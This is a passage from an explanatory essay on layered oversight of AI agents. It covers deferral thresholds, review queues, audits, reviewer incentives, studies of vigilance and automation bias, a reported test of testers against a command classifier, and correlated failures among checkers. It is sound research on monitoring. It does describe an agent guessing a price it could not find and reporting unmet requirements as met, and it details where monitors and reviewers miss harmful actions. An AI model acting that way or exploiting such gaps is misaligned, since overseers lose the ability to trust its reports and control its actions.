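The simplest way to choose cases is *selective prediction*, in which the software decides a case only if its confidence score is above a threshold. A score used in the cost rule must be *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of the actions rated 2% likely to be harmful should turn out to be harmful. Ranking only requires the right order, so software that exaggerates small risks will still put the same 500 actions at the top if it orders them correctly. But when some actions could do far more damage than others, the ranking multiplies each action's probability of harm by its potential loss, so calibration matters again.

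DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on predictions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film preferences. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked whether it would act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, did so at 91%. Without the accuracy figure, models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low in some conditions and as much as 27 points too high in others.

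Newer models have replaced these eight, but a company can't assume a new model's threshold is sensible without measuring it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a small model on worked cost calculations, which taught it to apply the rule but not to judge its own reliability. When given the accuracy figure, it made the right choice almost every time, including on a kind of prediction it hadn't trained on. When they withheld the figure, it was right about 84% of the time and made up accuracy estimates.

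*Learning to defer* also takes the reviewer's abilities into account. The software trains on people's past decisions as well as the correct answers, so it can learn to send a person the cases the person is likely to get right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) tested this on images from 100 categories, with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on some categories and guessed on the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, their method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one based on confidence scores. Outside that range, the two methods were about equally accurate.

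That is a small gain, and the method needs good records of reviewers' decisions to achieve it. It compares the software's chance of being right with the person's, so a poor estimate of either can send a case to whichever is less likely to be right. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds that such methods typically treat human accuracy and effort as fixed. Old records may not predict how well a reviewer performs when given only the hard cases, or far more cases than before.

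### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found a way to set the threshold without assuming that the confidence score is calibrated. In *Trust or Escalate*, they used AI models as judges to predict which of two AI-written texts most people would prefer.

Their method needs examples with known human verdicts, 500 in their main test. It starts with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999. It counts how often the AI judge disagrees with people on the examples that pass the threshold, and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the target disagreement rate. With at least 90% probability, the judge will then disagree with people no more often than the target rate on the new cases it decides. To save money, a cheap model judges first and passes a case to a stronger one when it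 isn't confident enough. If even the strongest model isn't confident enough, the system abstains.

Jung and colleagues ran a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement. When they took GPT-4's confidence at face value, it decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of 1,000 trials. Their cascade met the target in 90.8% of trials but decided only 55.7% of cases. An overconfident judge therefore leaves more cases for people but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee can fail if the cases change, because the method assumes that new cases come from the same source as the 500 examples. That assumption may stop holding as soon as a coding agent gains access to a new tool.

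A guarantee of overall agreement is also nearly worthless when harm is rare, because a check that approves everything would meet it. A useful guarantee would have to limit the miss rate, and the company needs examples of harmful actions to measure that. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 5% of harmful actions, the company would have to test it on 59 of them and find no misses. At the invented example's base rate, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 randomly chosen actions to find that many, which would take four months.

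### Queues near full capacity

A team that can review 500 cases a day can't comfortably handle 499, because cases arrive at irregular intervals and some take longer than others. Time lost in a quiet hour doesn't come back in a busy one. In the simplest queueing model, both arrivals and review times vary at random and one reviewer works at a time. If the team can finish μ cases a day and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to verdict is 1/(μ − λ) days. For a team working around the clock, that gives these times:

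| Cases arriving a day | Share of capacity used | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 335 | 67% | 9 minutes |
| 450 | 90% | 29 minutes |
| 490 | 98% | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 499 | 99.8% | 24 hours |

Above 500 the queue never settles. Without the second check, it would grow by 4,590 cases a day.

Small changes in the software can use up reviewers' spare capacity. If the second check starts passing on 8% of false flags instead of 5%, reviewers receive 485 cases a day instead of 335, and the average time to a verdict rises from 9 minutes to more than an hour and a half. When the reviewer is what Baum and Laux call a gate, this delay stalls work and puts reviewers under pressure to approve faster, while with a switch, actions take effect before anyone has read them.

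One approach is to change the threshold for human review as the queue changes. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, write that social media platforms typically use a fixed threshold to decide which posts to send to moderators, and that this is inefficient because the numbers of posts and available moderators both fluctuate. Their rule weighs the risk of relying on the AI's prediction against the congestion that sending one more post to review would cause.

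Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best such rule for a language model that can pass questions to experts. The model should pass on a question when the expected harm from its own error outweighs the use of the expert's time plus the added delay to later questions. In tests that included medical exam questions, taking the queue into account mattered a great deal when experts fell behind, but made no difference when they finished each question before the next arrived.

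A moving threshold keeps average costs down, but an action that would be reviewed when reviewers are free may go through unreviewed when they are busy. A company that finds this unacceptable for its most dangerous actions has to keep spare review capacity for them. Saketos and colleagues also assume that experts are always right, so their rule doesn't account for reviewers who become careless as the queue grows.

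### Auditing what the checks passed

When software approves an action on its own, nobody finds out at that moment whether the approval was right. Saketos and colleagues show why this is a problem for a system that learns from its reviewers. If a few lucky early results make the system too confident about some type of question, it stops sending that type to experts and never gets the answers that would correct it. Their algorithm uses pessimistic estimates for types with little data, so it sends more of them for review at first. Lykouris and Weng mention another option, setting aside part of the reviewers' time to label cases separately.

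Random audits do this for actions that the checks have passed. Suppose reviewers examine *n* randomly chosen passed actions and find no harmful ones. If a share *r* of all passed actions is harmful, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance drops to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. With no failures in 300 samples, the bound is about 1%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. (The method of Jung and colleagues uses the same kind of bound.)

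Even the larger audit, of 3,000 actions, would establish little in the invented example. The checks pass about 99,665 actions a day without human review, so a bound of 0.1% allows about 100 missed harmful actions a day. The checks catch 85 or 86, so the software could miss more than half of all harmful actions and still have a clean audit. With 165 spare reviews a day, the audit would take 18 days. Reducing the bound to 0.02%, or 20 missed actions a day, would take 15,000 clean reviews and three months. That audit would probably fail because, at the true rate of 14 or 15 missed actions a day, a sample of that size would contain about two of them.

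The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every harmful action they see. If they catch 80%, the audit of 3,000 has to grow to 3,750. If the company changes one of its checks halfway through, the earlier samples describe software it no longer uses. Proving that an automated layer is very reliable can therefore take much of the human time that the layer was supposed to save.

Auditors can find more harmful actions by sampling some groups more heavily than others. The 165 spare reviews will include a harmful action about every three days if they all go to actions that the second check cleared, but only about every six weeks if they are spread evenly over everything the checks passed. A few should still go to the 94,910 actions that the first check passed, because any type of harm that it can't detect would be among them. The company then has to weight each group's results by the group's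 size to estimate the overall rate of harm.

Oversampling also helps test the checkers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A proportional sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Audits can wait, unlike escalated cases, so reviewers can do them in quiet hours and set them aside when flagged actions arrive. Audits can therefore fill most of reviewers' spare time without adding much to the queue.

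### Paying people to keep looking

The models above assume that reviewers will make an effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that better AI makes this effort more expensive. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, reviewers of a reliable system must check outputs that are almost always correct, and the pay needed to sustain their effort rises sharply as the system improves. A rational company may then delay adopting the AI, do without oversight, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

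Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer knows *p* and chooses a level of effort *e*, which the employer can't observe. The reviewer catches an AI error with probability *q*(*e*), and *c*(*e*) is the time and trouble that effort takes. The reviewer cares only about pay and effort. Pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct, and it can't be negative.

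If the employer pays *R* for each correct output, a little more effort earns the reviewer *R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*), where *q*′(*e*) is the resulting increase in the chance of catching an error. The factor *p* is there because effort only matters when the AI is wrong. The reviewer stops adding effort when this gain equals the extra cost, *c*′(*e*). To sustain a given level of effort, the employer therefore has to pay

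*R* = *c*′(*e*) / (*p* × *q*′(*e*))

which grows as 1/*p*. In the simplest case, where *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, getting a reviewer to catch 80% of errors costs 8 units of pay per correct output when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. It costs 80 units when the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and 800 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Checking only a random sample of outputs and paying for the correct ones doesn't avoid this growth. Yin and colleagues also prove that under any rule that rewards accuracy alone, however elaborate, the required pay still rises without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

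How far these results apply outside the model depends on its assumptions, most importantly that pay depends only on final accuracy, so the employer mostly rewards outputs that the AI got right by itself. Suppose the employer instead pays only for errors that the reviewer catches. In the same simple case, the bounty is still 800 units when the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, but the reviewer earns it so rarely that average pay is 0.64 units per task, whatever the value of *p*. A reviewer who dislikes risk would want more, and the employer needs some way to confirm each catch.

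Yin and colleagues propose a steadier version, in which the employer plants errors in a small share of tasks and pays a bonus for catching them. If one task in twenty contains a planted error and each catch earns 16 units, the reviewer again catches 80% of errors for 0.64 units per task, no matter how good the AI becomes. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, if the employer has enough of them.

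Most reviewers also care about more than pay. Huang and colleagues model a worker who has a personal stake in whether the task succeeds. Even for this worker, the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so it can be rational to stop checking if the AI is good enough. A slight difference in two workers' ability to spot errors can lead one to check the AI's work and the other to accept it unread.

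Less effort per case can be appropriate, though, since under the basic rule a company should also review fewer actions as *p* falls. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among many projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result, because the worker uses the time saved on checking for more projects. If the worker overrates the AI, a better one can make the joint result worse. The contracting problem is therefore confined to cases where a review is still worthwhile for the company but not for the reviewer. In the invented example, a harmful action costs the company $10,000 and may cost the person who approved it nothing.

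Experiments support the idea that people put in more effort when they expect to gain more from it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses meant to encourage people to question an AI's advice improved the joint human-AI results, but people found the work more demanding and completed fewer tasks. The claim that the required pay grows as 1/*p* is a mathematical result about an idealised reviewer, and neither finding confirms it.

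The formula suggests two remedies. One is to make checking easier, as Cachon recommends in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. Halving the effort it takes halves the required reward. The other is to give reviewers cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong. Bastani and Cachon favour AI with predictable weaknesses, since people then know where to look.

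A cascade has a similar effect. In the simple case above, a reviewer reading random actions from the invented example would need a reward of 800 units per correct verdict to catch 80% of the harmful ones. A reviewer reading the 335 actions that both checks flagged would need only about 3 units, because a quarter of those actions are harmful. An auditor reading a random sample of the actions the checks passed would need about 5,500, because almost none of them are harmful. Auditors therefore need planted cases most. If one in twenty of the cases they read were planted, this would use about 8 of the 165 spare reviews each day.

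## Experiments on people who monitor and approve

In the invented example, reviewers caught 80% of the harmful actions they examined, a figure chosen for convenience. Psychologists have measured how much people actually catch since the 1940s, and the rates vary widely. Experienced readers of medical images can become twice as likely to miss a tumour if tumours have been rare recently, or if a machine has just marked the image as normal.

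### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by radar. The observers were well trained and had good reason to stay alert, but they missed more and more blips as a flight wore on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. In later experiments with many other tasks, performance levelled off after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half the loss came in the first 15.

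Mackworth could reduce or even remove the decline by giving people a half-hour break, interrupting them with a telephone call, or telling them how well they were doing. Klein and Feltmate recount that urging people to pay attention had no effect. An organisation that responds to a missed case by reminding its reviewers to be careful is using the same method.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may get worse at telling a signal from its background, or they may see it as well as before but become more reluctant to report it. Klein and Feltmate discuss the simpler possibility that people go for stretches without looking. That would be especially dangerous on an approval screen, where a user who has stopped reading can still press "approve".

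The Clock Test differs from most review work because a double step is over in a moment, whereas a flagged command stays on the screen until somebody answers. Experiments on searching for rare targets are a closer match to review work.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people whether a tool was present among overlapping, see-through pictures. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one display in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

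Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong key. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer targets if they can take back a hasty answer. But in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often, even when they could correct their answers. A short delay with an undo button might still be worth adding to an approval screen because it takes so little time and effort.

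The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast screening service over nine months, so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap. False alarms in the later session did not send patients for further tests, so the radiologists may have been more willing to flag cases.

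These results support the earlier suggestion that a cascade should weaken the prevalence effect, although none of the experiments tested a cascade. However, people seem to respond to how often they meet each kind of target, as well as to how often they find any target.

In a game where players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection across all the items rose with the logarithm of frequency, with a close fit. A reviewer who sees many ordinary mistakes, such as overwritten files, could therefore still miss the one command that sends a password to a stranger.

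### When the machine is wrong

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave wrong instructions for 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

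Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, adds that nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. On average they guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they didn't make these errors because they overrated it. Students who thought it gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors of both kinds, so distrust may have helped, but it was far from enough to prevent the errors.

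Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Based on Skitka's averages, the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and lost about 6 on the other 12. If people reacted the same way to a less reliable aid, it would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is reasonable for a laboratory task but not for a check whose failures include deleted databases.

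Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators they could consult. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

Radiologists have more evidence than a student with four gauges, because the image contains much of what they need. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

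| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got most of the misleading cases wrong. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a hospital would expect, so the percentages don't apply to practice. The table also compares results for right and wrong suggestions, but doesn't include results for radiologists working alone. Some of those 12 mammograms may have been difficult even without a misleading suggestion.

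A smaller experiment filled that gap. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recruited ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, and tracked their eye movements. The readers first judged the mammograms alone, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, so their miss rate roughly doubled.

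False alarms from the same tool did no such harm. When it marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% when they worked alone. Designers of a layered system should probably worry more about problems the software fails to flag than about its false alarms, at least when the reviewers are experts. Both kinds of error mislead beginners more easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings reduced how often inexperienced readers called a scan unremarkable, from 19 in 30 readings to 7 in 30. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 19 in 30. The study had only nine readers, so this is suggestive at best.

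People who judge a case correctly don't always act on that judgment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when trainee radiologists classified an image correctly but the AI's estimate was wrong, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. A company that tests whether its reviewers can recognise a dangerous action should also test whether they will stop it.

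### Adding a second person

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person would catch the errors one person makes by following the machine too readily. They compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone, using the same flight simulator. Each pair had a pilot and a co-pilot, and both were responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions just as often as the individuals did.

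In the same experiment, teaching students about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but they overlooked just as many events when the aid didn't flag them. This makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. When an automated check misses a dangerous action, nothing on the screen reminds the reviewer of the training.

People also tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested for this effect in people who work after a machine. They asked 42 participants to find defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was reliable for most of the session but missed five defects towards the end. On average, people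 working alone found 4.2 of those five, missing 16%, and people working after the robot found 3.3, missing about 34%.

The people who followed the robot still searched almost the whole surface of the boards and took their time. Cymek and colleagues think they looked with less attention, which is hard to measure. The eye-tracking experiment on mammograms had a similar result. For cancers the AI tool missed, readers' gaze settled on the image 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 without it, which seems too small a difference to explain a 32-point drop in detection. A supervisor who checks that reviewers open every file and spend enough time on it could easily miss this kind of failure.

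Loafing also seems to depend on how good the partner is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises earlier experiments in which people didn't loaf behind a moderately reliable partner and worked harder to make up for a poor one. This fits the incentive models, in which a better AI gives its reviewer less reason to check. So a miss rate measured when a reviewer worked with last year's software may underestimate how much the reviewer will miss once the software improves.

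### One dangerous command in a session

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that compared people with the automated check that was about to replace them. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and approved commands one at a time. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

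The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. These counts imply that the testers and the classifier both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
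|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused 6. If each command counts as a separate test, a shortfall that large would happen by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments.

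The testers were therefore weakest where they were needed, refusing only 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation fits well, since a command that looks harmless to a classifier may look harmless to a person too. If the vendor used a small set of commands, one or two especially deceptive ones could account for most of the difference.

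The usual measures of dependence would hardly have revealed this. The correlation between the testers' errors and the classifier's is about 0.09. Ghanem's ratio of actual to expected joint misses is 110 divided by 100, or 1.1. Because the testers missed nearly everything, this ratio couldn't have gone above about 1.16, so a value near 1 doesn't show that the two checks are independent. When one check is this weak, the number of cases it catches that the other misses is more informative.

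Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the vigilance decrement combined with the prevalence effect, since by then a tester had seen dozens of prompts and possibly nothing dangerous. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor assigned the timing at random, some of the drop could come from differences between people who get through 50 prompts in a session and people who don't.

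There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the catch rate of developers at work. Anthropic sells the classifier and published the study to justify making it the default. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and people may care less about deleting files they know belong to a test environment. But the testers knew they were being assessed, which might have made them more careful than usual. The counts also cover only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and they don't show how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier would have stopped.

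Even generous allowances are unlikely to raise the 13.6% to the 80% in the invented example. The experiment is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command. It is much weaker evidence about people who review only a few escalated cases, because the testers judged a long run of mostly routine prompts. A reviewer at the end of a cascade would see a shorter list with a much higher proportion of dangerous cases.

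### Making a case easier to check

One way to help reviewers is to show them more clearly what the software did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, run at Microsoft, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps, with screenshots, in a trace.

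In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, but working out the savings from a family's annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. The most common fault was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but still trusted it.

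Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary on finished tasks. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a written justification that linked to evidence, they recognised 52%. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, but took the longest. Each format was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants explained that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, an impression that a flowchart easily gives.

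For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace, with links from each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants judged answers with this interface and with the ordinary one. When they correctly spotted an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference of two decisions out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers.

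People did, however, become more confident in their judgements about the errors they missed, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. All these results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. The result is still worrying, because an organisation could easily mistake faster and more confident reviewers for better ones.

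The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers based it on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a green tick if the trace recorded it as met, even when it wasn't. Reviewers who relied on the ticks therefore had no independent check on the agent's work. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

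Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies with 731 participants, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned people more money. The cost-benefit models in the previous section would predict both results.

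Both sets of results can be right. If an AI highlights its route through a maze, anyone can see where the line crosses a wall, so the explanation exposes the error. A tick beside "found the youth ticket price" saves just as much effort but hides the error. For a coding agent, a separate program's list of the files a command would delete is more like the highlighted route, while the agent's own description of the command is more like the tick.

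### Planted cases

Planted cases address a different problem, which is that reviewers stop expecting to find anything. Many countries require a version of this at airports, where software inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found a fake. The practice is mainly meant to train and monitor screeners, which does not establish that it also helps them find real weapons.

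Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists several failed attempts, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Those bursts also raised false alarms.

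The probe experiments scattered the planted targets through the session instead. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and one real display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback to the 250 real displays helped the students find more of the real targets, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students, the detection rate for real targets rose from 68% to 76%.

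The gains depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students had to look for both Ts and Os. For 67 of them, the planted targets were all one letter, and these students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in the experiment with 32 students may explain this. Students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in planted displays, but they didn't examine more of each display.

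This is a problem for Yin and colleagues' suggestion to keep reviewers motivated by reusing an AI's past mistakes as planted cases. Doing so may train reviewers to find more of the failures the organisation already knows about without helping them find new kinds. Planting a wide variety of cases should help, since there was some benefit even for a letter that made up only a fifth of the planted targets.

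How often displays are planted also matters. Planted displays made up a sixth of the session in the first experiment and a quarter in the later ones, compared with one in twenty in the payment scheme of Yin and colleagues. The researchers attribute the benefit mainly to people believing that targets are more common, so planting fewer might help much less. Planting also competes with other uses of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases was no better at improving detection than having two people screen each case. However, planted cases also let an organisation measure its reviewers' miss rate directly.

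### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers could also commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations alone, then with AI advice, then with heatmaps explaining the advice. Without telling them, the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The article recommends that radiologists first read each image unaided and record their impression, but the experiment did not test this. The recommendation has some indirect support from the NHS readers, who, reading without the AI tool, found 71% of the cancers it missed. If they had written down those findings before turning the tool on, the findings would have stayed on record even when the tool flagged nothing.

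Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the order of human and AI answers in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they had already committed themselves.

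The value of that stubbornness depends on how the organisation combines the two verdicts. If either the person or the software can block an action, a reviewer who blocks something the software approved either causes a false alarm or catches something the software missed. If the person has the final say, a stubborn reviewer can also overturn a correct block. Judging first also requires a full review of every case, so it is practical only if the queue is short.

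## Experiments on whether AI checkers fail independently

A short review queue is safe only if the automated checks ahead of it handle everything else correctly. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often such checks fail together, first in student-written programs and more recently in AI models.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs that vote on their output, the kind Eckhardt and Lee modelled, fail independently. Engineers had begun to use such programs in aircraft and railway signalling, assuming that they would fail independently.

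Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, tested 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program because a common set would have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program.

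The programs were reliable, with six never failing and the average program failing on about 700 of the million inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others overlooked one case when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. Students at both universities made these mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers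 were surprisingly similar, which is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's theory of uneven difficulty.

Many of the shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Similarly, two AI checkers may be wrong about the same cases even if they give different reasons for their verdicts.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence. The failure rates UCLA had published were much higher than Knight and Leveson's, although one UCLA experiment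 may have used deliberately difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson added that UCLA's specifications prescribed so much of the design that the programs could not differ much.

That reply gives only one side of the dispute, but a later NASA experiment supports it. Four universities produced 20 programs using a development method close to UCLA's, and by Knight and Leveson's account, the programs' failures again weren't independent. John Kelly, one of their critics, co-authored the published study, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

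Voting still helped a great deal. In the original experiment, single programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three failed on about 40, a reduction of about 95%. If the programs had failed independently, multiplying their failure rates implies that the groups would have failed on about 1 input in a million, so the actual rate was over thirty times higher than an engineer would expect. This would be a good result for someone who wants fewer mistakes in ordinary work, but not for someone who needs a guarantee. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at all at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

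### The same task for coding agents

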